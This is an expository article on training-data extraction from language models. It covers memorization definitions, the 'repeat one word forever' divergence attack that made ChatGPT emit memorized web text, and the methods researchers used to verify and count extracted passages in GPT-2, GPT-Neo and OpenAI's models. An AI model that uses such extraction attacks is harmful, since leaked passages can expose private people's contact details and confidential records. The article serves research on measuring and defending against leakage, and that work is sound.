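# Training-data extraction from aligned chat models through divergence attacks

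## Base models, chat models and memorized text

Training-data extraction is the recovery of text from a language model's training set by querying the model. It works on base models, which only continue the text they receive. Researchers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT, a later product from the same family, at first seemed to resist extraction. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted the model behind ChatGPT with scraps of Wikipedia, and almost none of its output matched known web text. A sibling model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation produced matches about forty times as often. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it stopped repeating the word after a few hundred repetitions, and in a small share of cases the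 text that came next matched something on the web word for word. The model had therefore kept at least some memorized text. It is still unclear how much of this text conversational training removes and how much it only makes harder to extract.

### Next-token training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Fifty tokens make about 38 English words. A base model learns from a large text corpus by one exercise repeated an enormous number of times: given the tokens so far, predict the next. The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

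Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to shrink the loss on each training document,

L(θ) = −log ∏ᵢ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where f_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one that it rated at 0.99 adds about 0.01. To write text, the model draws a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats.

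A model improves during training mostly by learning patterns that hold across many documents, such as grammar, stock phrases and the usual structure of a news story. Some tokens, such as the last four digits of a particular person's phone number, follow no such pattern, and the model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Once a model has memorized a passage, the opening words are enough to make it produce the rest, because each correct token becomes part of the context for the next one.

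Carlini and colleagues found hundreds of memorized passages in GPT-2. Many researchers had doubted that large models memorized enough to matter, because they associated memorization with overfitting, meaning a loss much lower on training text than on unseen text, and large models show hardly any such gap. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss, even though OpenAI had passed its 40 gigabytes of text through the model roughly twelve times. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the gap is an average, so it can stay small even when a model has memorized particular passages.

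### Chat training and the chat template

A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, like a page of exam questions. OpenAI's documentation for *davinci-002*, one of the few base models the company sold, describes such models as "not trained with instruction following". Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, usually in two phases. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference training, people rate the model's answers against guidelines, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This phase also teaches the model to decline certain requests.

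The two phases together can be called chat training, though most researchers say "alignment". In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) deliberately give that word no formal definition, because companies mean different things by it and publish little about how they do it. They instead characterize an aligned model by what it should not do, which for their purposes is reproduce its training data. They also observe that copying is no longer the obvious way to score well once raters score the output. A base model gains from reproducing a training document exactly, but an assistant gains nothing by reciting a stranger's web page in reply to a greeting. Raters judge only what the model outputs, so their ratings don't directly penalize what its parameters store.

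The second change is to the input. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which announced the developer version of ChatGPT's model, explains that earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new ones take a sequence of messages with metadata, which the service converts into tokens in a fixed format. This format is called the chat template. If a user types "Hello, how are you doing?", the model receives a marker for the system turn, the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant", a marker for the user's turn, the greeting, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The input ends there, and the model predicts the next token, as a base model does. The tokens it produces make up the reply. The service adds the markers, and in an ordinary chat the user cannot remove or rewrite them.

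Microsoft, which offers the same model through its cloud service, describes the difference as "text-in and text-out" against "conversation-in and message-out". Someone trying to extract text from a base model can supply the first half of a passage, and the natural continuation is the second half. With a chat model, the first half sits inside the user's turn, and the marker for the assistant's turn separates it from the model's reply. A chat model could therefore retain all its memorized text and still reproduce little of it, because its replies start at a point where web pages do not continue. Chat products normally combine chat training with a chat template, so a low rate of copying alone does not show which of them is responsible.

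### What counts as memorized

Let Gen be the model's generation routine, which turns a prompt into an output, and let X be the training set. Nasr and colleagues used two definitions of memorization in 2023.

- **Extractable memorization.** An example x from X is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- **Discoverable memorization.** For a training string [p||x], meaning a passage p followed directly by x, the part x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.

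The equation is the same in both, but an outsider has to invent p, while someone with the training set can look it up.

Take an invented harbour notice that happens to be in the training set: "The night ferry to Larkholm leaves the north pier at ten past six, except on market days." Let p be "The night ferry to Larkholm" and let x be everything after it. If the developer feeds the model p and the model returns x exactly, x is discoverably memorized. Now suppose a stranger who has never seen the notice prompts the model with five random words from Wikipedia, thousands of times over, and one of the outputs contains x. Then x is extractably memorized. If the model produces x only after those exact opening words, which no stranger would think to type, x is discoverable and for practical purposes not extractable. (In real tests the notice would be too short to count, since researchers usually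 require a run of at least 50 copied tokens.)

A developer auditing its own model would naturally measure discoverable memorization, while extractable memorization is what an attacker can get. The discoverable amount is not a strict upper limit on the extractable amount, though researchers have often treated it as one. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found passages that an open model produced under random prompts but had not produced when prompted with the text that precedes them in the training data. They suspected that the earlier test of discoverability had missed these passages because it accepted only the model's single most probable continuation.

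Both definitions have a loophole. A capable model will repeat any sentence it is asked to repeat, so Gen(p) = x holds for every sentence, including one written after training ended. Carlini and colleagues noticed this and avoided it by using only short prompts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue for a more general remedy, a matched comparison. In the ferry case, that means testing the model on a similar notice that the harbour put up after training ended. If the model completes the new notice as readily as the old one, ferry notices are predictable, and completing the old one is not evidence of memorization.

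They add a second condition, that the text must come out within a realistic number of attempts. If the chance of producing a passage on one attempt is q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model may still have memorized such a passage, because comparable unseen text may be even less probable. Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorization and extractability can differ by testing Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, prompting it throughout with the book's own preceding words. By their comparison with a later novel by the same author, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of it would come out word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. A different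 comparison text or query limit would change these percentages, but not the conclusion for chat models that failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

Verbatim memorization is narrower than what people ordinarily mean by a model's knowledge. Given "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", GPT-2 continued with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. Carlini and colleagues grant that this is memorization in some abstract sense, but such a fact appears in many documents and wordings, and a model can produce it without copying any one of them. They were looking for strings that a model had picked up from very few sources, so they graded each string by k, the number of training documents that contain it, and were more concerned when k was small. Nasr and colleagues dropped the limit on k. Their definition therefore covers both a software licence that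 thousands of sites repost and one person's email signature, so the number of extracted passages is a poor guide to how sensitive they are.

The definition excludes imitation of style, so a sonnet in Shakespeare's manner that reuses none of his lines does not count as copying. It also excludes close paraphrases and passages with one word changed in every sentence, which is one reason verbatim tests tend to understate how much a model has retained.

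Developers train models on material that other people own or do not want repeated. The web scrapes contain names, home addresses and phone numbers. Much of this is public, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a person who posts contact details for a software project has not agreed to have a chatbot repeat them to strangers in an unrelated conversation. The scrapes also contain copyrighted books and news articles, and courts are now considering whether a model that can reproduce such a work contains a copy of it. The most serious case is text that was never public. Google trained Gmail's autocomplete on users' private messages, and companies increasingly train models on medical, financial and legal records, where even one extracted passage could be a breach of confidence.

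### The three OpenAI models

Much of the evidence about chat models comes from three systems that OpenAI offered through its paid API and never released for download. OpenAI has not published their training data, so people outside the company cannot directly check whether an output is copied from it.

OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo at its release as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". Willison (2023) recorded the launch on his software blog that day, in *1st March 2023*. OpenAI tuned the model for conversation, gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021 and did not disclose its size. The name refers to a series of versions, since OpenAI told developers it would keep moving the label to whichever version it currently recommended. A result for "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the summer of 2023 may therefore not hold for the same name a year later.

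gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (the instruct model) has the same knowledge cutoff as gpt-3.5-turbo but no chat template. OpenAI's documentation lists it as compatible only with the older Completions interface, where the user supplies plain text and the model continues it. That makes it the nearest available stand-in for the base model underneath gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has not released. Nasr and colleagues class the instruct model as unaligned, and the 2023 paper in places calls it the base model, but it may have had some preference training. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said only that its training resembled that of earlier Instruct models, and referred readers to the 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, a family of models trained with human feedback. A gap between the two models could therefore reflect the chat template, the conversational part of chat training, or some other difference that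 OpenAI has not described.

Even less is public about gpt-4, a chat model that Nasr and colleagues presume is much larger than gpt-3.5-turbo. They also cite OpenAI's safety documentation for gpt-4, which lists regurgitating memorized text among the behaviours to curb and describes training the model to refuse some types of request, including attempts at data extraction.

Repeating the original experiments on these models is now difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the instruct model and 23 October for the other two. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of them.

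## How extracted text is verified and counted

Since OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, the obvious way to check whether an output was copied from it is to search the public web. When Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2, they searched for suspicious outputs on Google and counted those they found online. They confirmed about 600 passages, roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, and acknowledged that the true amount of memorized text was probably much larger because checking by hand was slow.

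In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested whether slow checking had kept earlier counts of extracted text low. They ran the same kind of attack on nine open models whose training data is public, prompting each with random five-token strings from Wikipedia, but used a computer to compare the outputs with the training set. Each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorized strings, so the earlier attack had worked better than its counts suggested.

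### A stand-in for the training set

For closed models, Nasr and colleagues built a substitute for the training data, called AUXDATASET, by merging four of the largest public text collections made for training language models. The Pile (400 gigabytes) mixes Wikipedia, code and web pages. RefinedWeb (1,080 gigabytes) consists largely of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. RedPajama (2,240 gigabytes) is an attempt to recreate the data behind Meta's LLaMA models, and Dolma (5,600 gigabytes) is mostly Common Crawl pages, with some code and scientific papers. The researchers removed duplicate documents because the collections overlap. For instance, RedPajama and Dolma both contain a complete copy of an older collection called C4. The sizes given here are after deduplication and total about nine terabytes.

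An output that shares a long passage with AUXDATASET almost certainly reproduces text from the web. The match doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on that copy, but much of the training data for models like ChatGPT comes from large web scrapes, and the only other explanation is that the model composed the same passage independently.

Reading nine terabytes from start to finish for every output would take far too long, so the researchers indexed the collection with a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, and any string that occurs in the word is the beginning of one of them. A suffix array lists the starting positions of the suffixes in alphabetical order. Counting positions from 0, the list for "banana" is:

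a (5), ana (3), anana (1), banana (0), na (4), nana (2)

A search for "nan" starts near the middle of the list, at "anana". This comes before "nan" in the alphabet, so only later entries can match. The middle one of those, "na", also comes before "nan", which leaves "nana". It begins with "nan", so the string occurs in the word at position 2. A search for "nab" follows the same path and fails at "nana". Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching an index with a trillion entries takes only about forty comparisons.

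The AUXDATASET index takes up 45 terabytes, five times the size of the text. Nasr and colleagues split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one at a time, checking all the outputs against each part. Building the index and running every search for the paper took three weeks on one large cloud machine.

### Why fifty tokens

Short matches can happen by accident rather than through memorization. For example, one ChatGPT output contained the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which also occurs in the reference data. To find how long accidental matches can be, Nasr and colleagues measured the overlap between RedPajama and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they set the threshold for memorization at twice that length, 50 tokens.

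"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes its 50-token threshold as "somewhat arbitrary". A lower threshold would raise every count and a higher one would reduce it, but testing other values did not change how the models compared. The threshold excludes short secrets, such as a phone number that a model has memorized without the text around it.

The researchers required high entropy as well as a 50-token match, meaning that the string must be varied enough to be hard to guess. Without this requirement, a run of blank spaces or a long list of numbers could count, even though such a match is uninformative.

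### Three counts

Researchers turn these matches into a measure of leakage in three ways, and the results can differ widely for the same amount of copying. Suppose that three invented models each write 100 outputs of 500 tokens:

| What the model copies | Share of tokens memorized | Unique 50-token strings | Share of outputs with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output is a 500-token software licence | 1% | 451 | 1% |
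| Ten outputs each contain a different 50-token passage | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| Ten outputs all contain the same 50-token passage | 1% | 1 | 10% |

The share of output tokens that are memorized includes repeats, so a model that emitted the same licence over and over would score very high while revealing almost nothing. Repetition also affects comparisons between real models. RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model emitted nearly twice the share of memorized tokens that LLaMA 65B did, but LLaMA produced slightly more distinct strings.

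Counting unique strings corrects for repetition but overcounts long passages, since the 500-token licence contains 451 overlapping strings of 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues limit this in their 2025 paper by counting a string as unique only if no other extracted string lies within a set edit distance of it. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The count also grows with the amount of text sampled, so models can be compared only when the same amount of text is sampled from each. The researchers collected a billion tokens from each open model but far fewer from OpenAI's instruct model, where a billion would have cost $2,000.

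The share of outputs with at least one match is the measure closest to what an ordinary user might notice. However, a 50-token match counts the same as a whole chapter, and the share rises with output length because longer outputs have more chances to contain a match.

The same measure can vary between runs. With random Wikipedia prompts, the instruct model's share of memorized tokens was 0.85% in one test and 2.48% in a smaller test of 1,000 outputs. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the shares were 0.02% and 0.08%. The ratio between the models varied much less, at roughly forty to one in the first test and thirty to one in the second.

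### What the automatic search misses

AUXDATASET contains only part of what OpenAI trained on, so searching it undercounts memorized text. To estimate by how much, Nasr and colleagues returned to the older method of searching the web by hand. They split 494 ChatGPT outputs into 50-token pieces and looked for each piece on Google. They found 150 of the 494 outputs on the web, whereas the AUXDATASET search had identified only 70.

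Part of that difference arises because the people searching Google accepted text that appeared "nearly verbatim" on a page, while the automatic test required at least 80% of an output's tokens to lie in exact 50-token matches. The rest presumably comes from pages that AUXDATASET lacks. Enlarging the collection might not help much. When the researchers cut it to a random 200 gigabytes, they still found almost 20% of the matches, and the curve they fitted to such cuts suggests that doubling the full nine terabytes would add only about 20% more. On the sample of 494, that would raise the automatic count from 70 to about 84.

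The estimate assumes that the new text would resemble the old. Among the four collections, RefinedWeb is more than twice the size of The Pile but matched fewer of ChatGPT's outputs, so the kind of text matters as well as the amount. A difference between two models may therefore partly reflect how much of each one's training data is in AUXDATASET. Nasr and colleagues detected over ten times as many unique strings from Mistral 7B as from the similarly capable Falcon 7B, but they doubt that the choice of reference data could explain a gap that large.

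The undercount is less severe than it might be because models are much more likely to memorize text that is repeated many times in their training data, and text that is repeated many times on the web is also more likely to be in AUXDATASET.

### Ranking outputs without a reference collection

An attacker without the nine-terabyte index needs another way to identify which of thousands of outputs are memorized. Nasr and colleagues note that without such a method, their work would measure memorization but would not strictly be an extraction attack. They used a test that Carlini and colleagues had devised for GPT-2.

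The test starts from perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A passage has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.01 if it gives every token 0.99. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does a page that repeats one phrase, because the repetition is easy to predict. The test therefore divides perplexity by the text's entropy under zlib, a standard compression program. A repeated phrase compresses to very few bytes, so its score stays high. A person's email signature compresses poorly, so if the model still predicts it easily, the score is low and memorization is the likely reason.

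At the test's lowest threshold, Nasr and colleagues report a precision (the share of selected outputs that really are memorized) above 30% when checked with Google and 15% when checked against AUXDATASET. Precision stayed roughly level up to a threshold of 1.5 and then fell. They call this high precision, but picking outputs from the sample at random would have done about as well, since Google confirmed 150 of the 494 outputs (30%) and AUXDATASET confirmed 70 (14%). The test may have worked better on GPT-2, but the evidence for memorization in ChatGPT comes from the searches.

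### Estimating what more queries would find

Each count covers only the queries the researchers paid for, and early extraction rates are a poor guide to the total. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, at first yielded more unique memorized strings than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but as sampling continued it produced new strings less often, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate a population they cannot count. They catch and mark N fish in a lake, release them to mix with the rest, then catch K more and count the number L that are marked. The estimated population is NK/L. With 100 marked fish in the lake and 10 marked fish in a second catch of 50, the estimate is 500.

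The capture-recapture formula assumes that every memorized string is equally likely to appear in a sample, but models emit some strings far more often than others. If a model emits 100 strings constantly and 10,000 rarely, two samples might each contain all 100 common strings and 100 of the rare ones. On average, the samples would share only one rare string, so the overlap, L, would be 101. The formula would then give 200 × 200 / 101, or about 396 strings, when the true number is 10,100.

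Nasr and colleagues used the Good-Turing estimator instead, which makes no such assumption. It estimates the chance that the next memorized emission will be new from the strings that have appeared exactly once:

Pr(next is new) ≈ (strings seen once) / (all emissions so far)

Suppose a model has produced 100 different memorized strings, of which 93 appeared once, 4 twice and 3 three times. ChatGPT's outputs had a similar pattern. That makes 93 + 8 + 9 = 110 emissions, so the chance that the next one is new is 93/110, or about 85%. This works because, if one of the 110 emissions is picked at random, its string is missing from the other 109 only if it was one of the 93 that appeared once.

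To look further ahead, the researchers simulated the next emission using these probabilities, updated the counts and repeated. For example, if the 111th emission is a new string, the number of strings seen once rises from 93 to 94, and if it repeats one of those 93, the number falls to 92. As repeats accumulate, the chance of a new string drops and the simulated total levels off. The method also needs a smoothing step, because the counts of rarely seen strings are noisy.

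Good-Turing estimates come out too low when the sample is small. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B output, the method predicted about 3.6 million unique strings, but Nasr and colleagues then extracted over 30 million by generating 500 times as much text. Three other population estimators from ecology gave still lower figures. For ChatGPT, Good-Turing gave at least 1.5 million strings, but the researchers advised against relying on that figure because they had less than a thousandth of the examples the method had needed to give a stable estimate for GPT-Neo. They preferred to assume that the number of unique strings would grow with the amount of generated text as it had for GPT-Neo, which led them to hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text. This estimate depends on extraction slowing in the same way in two very different models, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

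### Matches with text the model never saw

All these counts treat a long verbatim match as proof of memorization. In 2025 Liu and colleagues, and separately Morris and colleagues, argued that such matches are unreliable evidence because language models can also complete real text word for word without having trained on it. Cooper and colleagues answered in 2026 that the evidence is sound if researchers first measure how often this happens, which they did through their matched comparison with text from after the training cutoff.

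Two test cases show that an extraction experiment without a control can be misleading. In the first, when asked to repeat Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct did so exactly for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones. The second used a published test that counts a sentence as memorized if some prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. Llama 2 13B passed on a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, with a 14-token prompt. It also passed, with a 22-token prompt, on a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training had ended. That prompt contained several words from the remark, which the test allowed.

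Their general method gives each suspected passage s a score, usually the probability that the model produces it after its true opening words, and gives the same score to N comparable passages that the model cannot have seen. They then compute

p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and claim memorization only if p(s) is below a limit chosen in advance. With 5,000 unseen passages and a limit of 0.1%, a passage must outscore the fifth-highest of them. An unseen passage of the same kind would then pass at most 0.1% of the time, averaged over possible choices of the comparison set.

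A test of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia compared 5,000 passages from entries dated before the training cutoff with 5,000 from 2024. When the model had to supply 10 tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly, but also about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed 37 training passages and one unseen passage, which reused older text. Longer continuations were also stronger evidence of memorization when scored by probability. With false positives limited to 0.1% of unseen passages, a 10-token continuation needed a probability of at least 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token one needed only about nine in a million.

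That single exception shows the method's main difficulty, which is finding text that the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whole books. For *The Hunger Games*, their comparison text was a 2025 novel in the same series that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen in training. They had to remove such quotations before setting the threshold. They reply to the 2025 objection by arguing that neither group had removed near-duplicates of training text from its supposedly unseen examples, so some of what looked like independent invention was probably memorized.

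Their experiments mostly prompt the model with the start of a known passage, whereas Nasr and colleagues let the model write freely and searched for whatever came out, so the Wikipedia result does not transfer exactly. It still supports the 50-token rule, since even a model that had just read the preceding 50 tokens almost never produced the next 50 of an unseen article. The news-article check behind the rule was a weaker control, because it compared journalists with other writers and not with a model that had learned from them. A direct control for free sampling would search for the same outputs in text written after the training cutoff. The matches most open to doubt are formulaic, such as ChatGPT's alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates. The least doubtful include working web addresses containing random strings, which no model could have predicted.

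### Near copies

Exact matching can also undercount memorization, because a single changed word can break a 50-token run. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memorization this misses. In one example, Llama 1 13B receives the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Its most probable continuation differs slightly from the book, so a test that checks only that continuation would miss the memorization. But the model produces the exact text with probability 0.143, or about one attempt in seven. Including two near copies raises the total probability to 0.358.

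More than a trillion strings differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens, so it is impossible to add up the probabilities of all the near copies. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues build continuations one token at a time, keep the 20 or so most probable at each step, and sum the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total because it includes only continuations they found, and computing it takes about as much work as drawing 20 samples. With OLMo 2 32B, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages were extractable when they allowed near copies, compared with 1.42% when they required exact ones. Allowing near copies raised the extraction probability of some passages from zero to over 0.85.

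Because the method requires the original passage in advance, it can show how readily a model leaks a particular book but cannot find near copies of unknown pages in free-form output. A looser search of AUXDATASET could in principle find them, but it would also return more coincidental matches, and the 25-token check covered only exact overlap.

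## Extraction from GPT-2 and later base models

Before 2020, training-data extraction had worked only on small models in artificial conditions, or when the attacker already knew something about the secret. Carlini and colleagues wanted to see what an outsider could extract from a large model trained in the normal way. They chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons, since OpenAI had collected its training data from pages linked on Reddit and anything the model leaked was already public. OpenAI had also never released the dataset, so the researchers could not use it, even by accident, when designing the attack.

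### The attack on GPT-2

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (Carlini et al., 2021) starts with the simplest approach. The researchers gave the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, only the start-of-text token and had it generate 256 tokens, choosing each from the 40 most probable candidates. They generated 200,000 outputs and ranked them by perplexity, expecting the model to assign unusually high probability to text it had memorized. The top-ranked outputs included copies of training data, among them the entire MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. But the guidelines appeared several hundred times, and most of the highly ranked outputs that were not memorized consisted of repeated phrases.

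To get more variety, the researchers generated two further sets of 200,000 outputs. For the first, they raised the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 10, a 100 to 1 preference for one token over another falls to about 1.6 to 1. They lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that the model would start with unusual text but could then follow a memorized passage without random choices diverting it. For the second, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens of web text from Common Crawl.

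They also tried six ways of ranking the outputs. Besides plain perplexity, they used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window, which can pick out a copied passage inside otherwise original text. The other four scores compared GPT-2's confidence with a yardstick that should not share its memories: a small GPT-2 model, a medium one, the zlib compression program, and GPT-2 itself reading the same text in lower case. (A model that has memorized a headline expects its capital letters.)

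The researchers ranked three sets of outputs by six scores, producing eighteen rankings. From the top 1,000 outputs in each ranking, they picked 100 after removing near-duplicates, which gave them 1,800 candidates. One of four authors searched for each candidate on Google, and the GPT-2 developers then checked all 1,800 against the training set. They confirmed 604, about a third, as memorized. Among outputs generated without a prompt, ranking by plain perplexity yielded 9 memorized texts per 100 candidates, while ranking by the zlib comparison yielded 59. The best combination, web-text prompts with zlib, yielded 67.

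Most of the 604 were ordinary public text. News accounted for 109, log files and error reports for 79, and licences and copyright notices for 54. But 46 non-news samples named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people. Some of the text GPT-2 reproduced came from a single training document, including the usernames of six people in an online chat and an 87-character random string that occurred only ten times in the training set. GPT-2 also reproduced pages that their owners had since taken down.

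Some outputs combined unrelated pieces of memorized text. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real 2013 murder and named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Counting copied passages does not measure this kind of harm, because no training document contains the accusation.

The researchers' follow-up tests suggested that GPT-2 had memorized far more than these 604 texts. They recovered a whole file of 1,450 lines by having the model continue one extracted piece of code. Small changes to a prompt could also greatly change how much the model reproduced. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi, and given "pi is 3.14159" it got 799 right. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorized texts found with web-text prompts when given the same short prompt again, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that came before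 the memorized part.

### Size, repetition and context

Another GPT-2 experiment hinted that repetition and model size make a passage more likely to leak. A page on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, listed many Reddit links, some far more often than others. The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page. The medium model produced about half of those, and the smallest produced none.

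That evidence came from a handful of links in one document. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same pattern across a whole training set. It used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. These models were trained on The Pile, which is public, so the researchers could measure discoverable memorization directly. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a training passage, took its most probable token at each step, and counted the passage as memorized if the result matched the real ending exactly.

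A random sample of The Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so they drew equal numbers of passages from each band of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They found that the share of passages a model could complete rose with each of three things:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, and the share climbed steadily as the number of copies multiplied.
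- **Length of the prompt.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after reading 50 tokens and 65% after reading 450.

A larger model might be better at guessing how a passage continues, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than smaller ones. These results rule out guessing as the main explanation. The test compared two models on the same text, whereas Cooper and colleagues later compared seen and unseen text on one model.

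The percentages above come from a sample that deliberately favours repeated text. When the researchers drew 1,000-token passages evenly from The Pile, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 7% and GPT-2 completed 2%. They concluded that the larger model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. They also found that models of this size rarely memorized text that occurred only once, which makes removing duplicates a promising defence.

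Google's T5 models, which learn to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, followed this pattern less closely. Larger T5 models memorized more than smaller ones, but a T5 model with 3 billion parameters completed only 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6%. T5 was also more likely to complete passages repeated about 140 times than passages repeated 160 to 200 times. The researchers found that the first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict however often it occurs.

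### A billion tokens from each model

By 2022, tests that used training text as prompts suggested that models memorize about 1% of their training data, while attacks by outsiders had confirmed about 600 memorized passages. The gap might have arisen because checking was slow, or because the true preceding text was a far better prompt than anything an outsider could write.

To separate the two, Nasr and colleagues changed little in the 2020 attack except the checking. They cut their five-token prompts from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, generated one continuation from each, and went on until they had a billion tokens per model. The rates differ by a factor of more than forty:

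| Base model | Parameters | Output tokens in a 50-token match | Unique 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

About one in 740 of GPT-2's output tokens belongs to a copied run, compared with one in 70 for RedPajama. The copied tokens come in long stretches, so most outputs contain none and a few contain many.

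The same model, GPT-2, had yielded 604 memorized passages in 2020, but comparing that number with the 165,628 strings counted in 2023 exaggerates the difference. The 2023 sample was about six and a half times as large, and each long copied passage adds many overlapping strings to the count. The 2020 figures alone are better evidence that checking was the bottleneck. Carlini and colleagues had generated 600,000 outputs but could read only 1,800 of them, and a third of those were memorized.

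Nasr and colleagues point out that GPT-Neo 6B can output nearly a gigabyte of training text, which must be stored somewhere in its parameters. They estimate that this text takes up about a tenth of the model's capacity, but they don't know whether the model would be better or worse without it.

### How well discoverable text predicts extractable text

Checking was mostly the problem, but not entirely. For GPT-Neo 6B, the researchers had a set of training passages that earlier work had already tested for discoverable memorization. They looked for the same passages in several hundred billion tokens of the model's output from random prompts:

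| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

If the two measures were independent, about 730 passages would be both discoverable and extracted, but the actual number is 1,799. The model's output contained 36% of the discoverable passages and 5% of the others. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about which documents are most at risk by testing with true prefixes, which takes much less compute than generating hundreds of billions of tokens.

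The test is less useful for showing that a document is safe from extraction. Of the 2,417 passages extracted with random prompts, the test had classified 618, about a quarter, as not memorized.

Some of the 3,211 discoverable passages that never appeared would presumably come out with more sampling, while others may need an opening that random prompts are unlikely to lead to. Nasr and colleagues take the figure as a sign that better attacks are possible. The percentages are also specific to this set of passages. About 30% of them were discoverable, compared with roughly 1% of The Pile as a whole, so the set probably contains far more repeated text than a random sample would. Repetition makes a passage easier to find by either method, which accounts for some of the agreement between them.

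### Training for many passes

For any single document, training on the dataset several times is much the same as adding copies of that document. After the early passes, the model has learned most of what documents share, and more of the remaining loss comes from details that it can only memorize. GPT-2 made about twelve passes over its data, so it trained about 400 times on a link that occurred 33 times on the Pastebin page.

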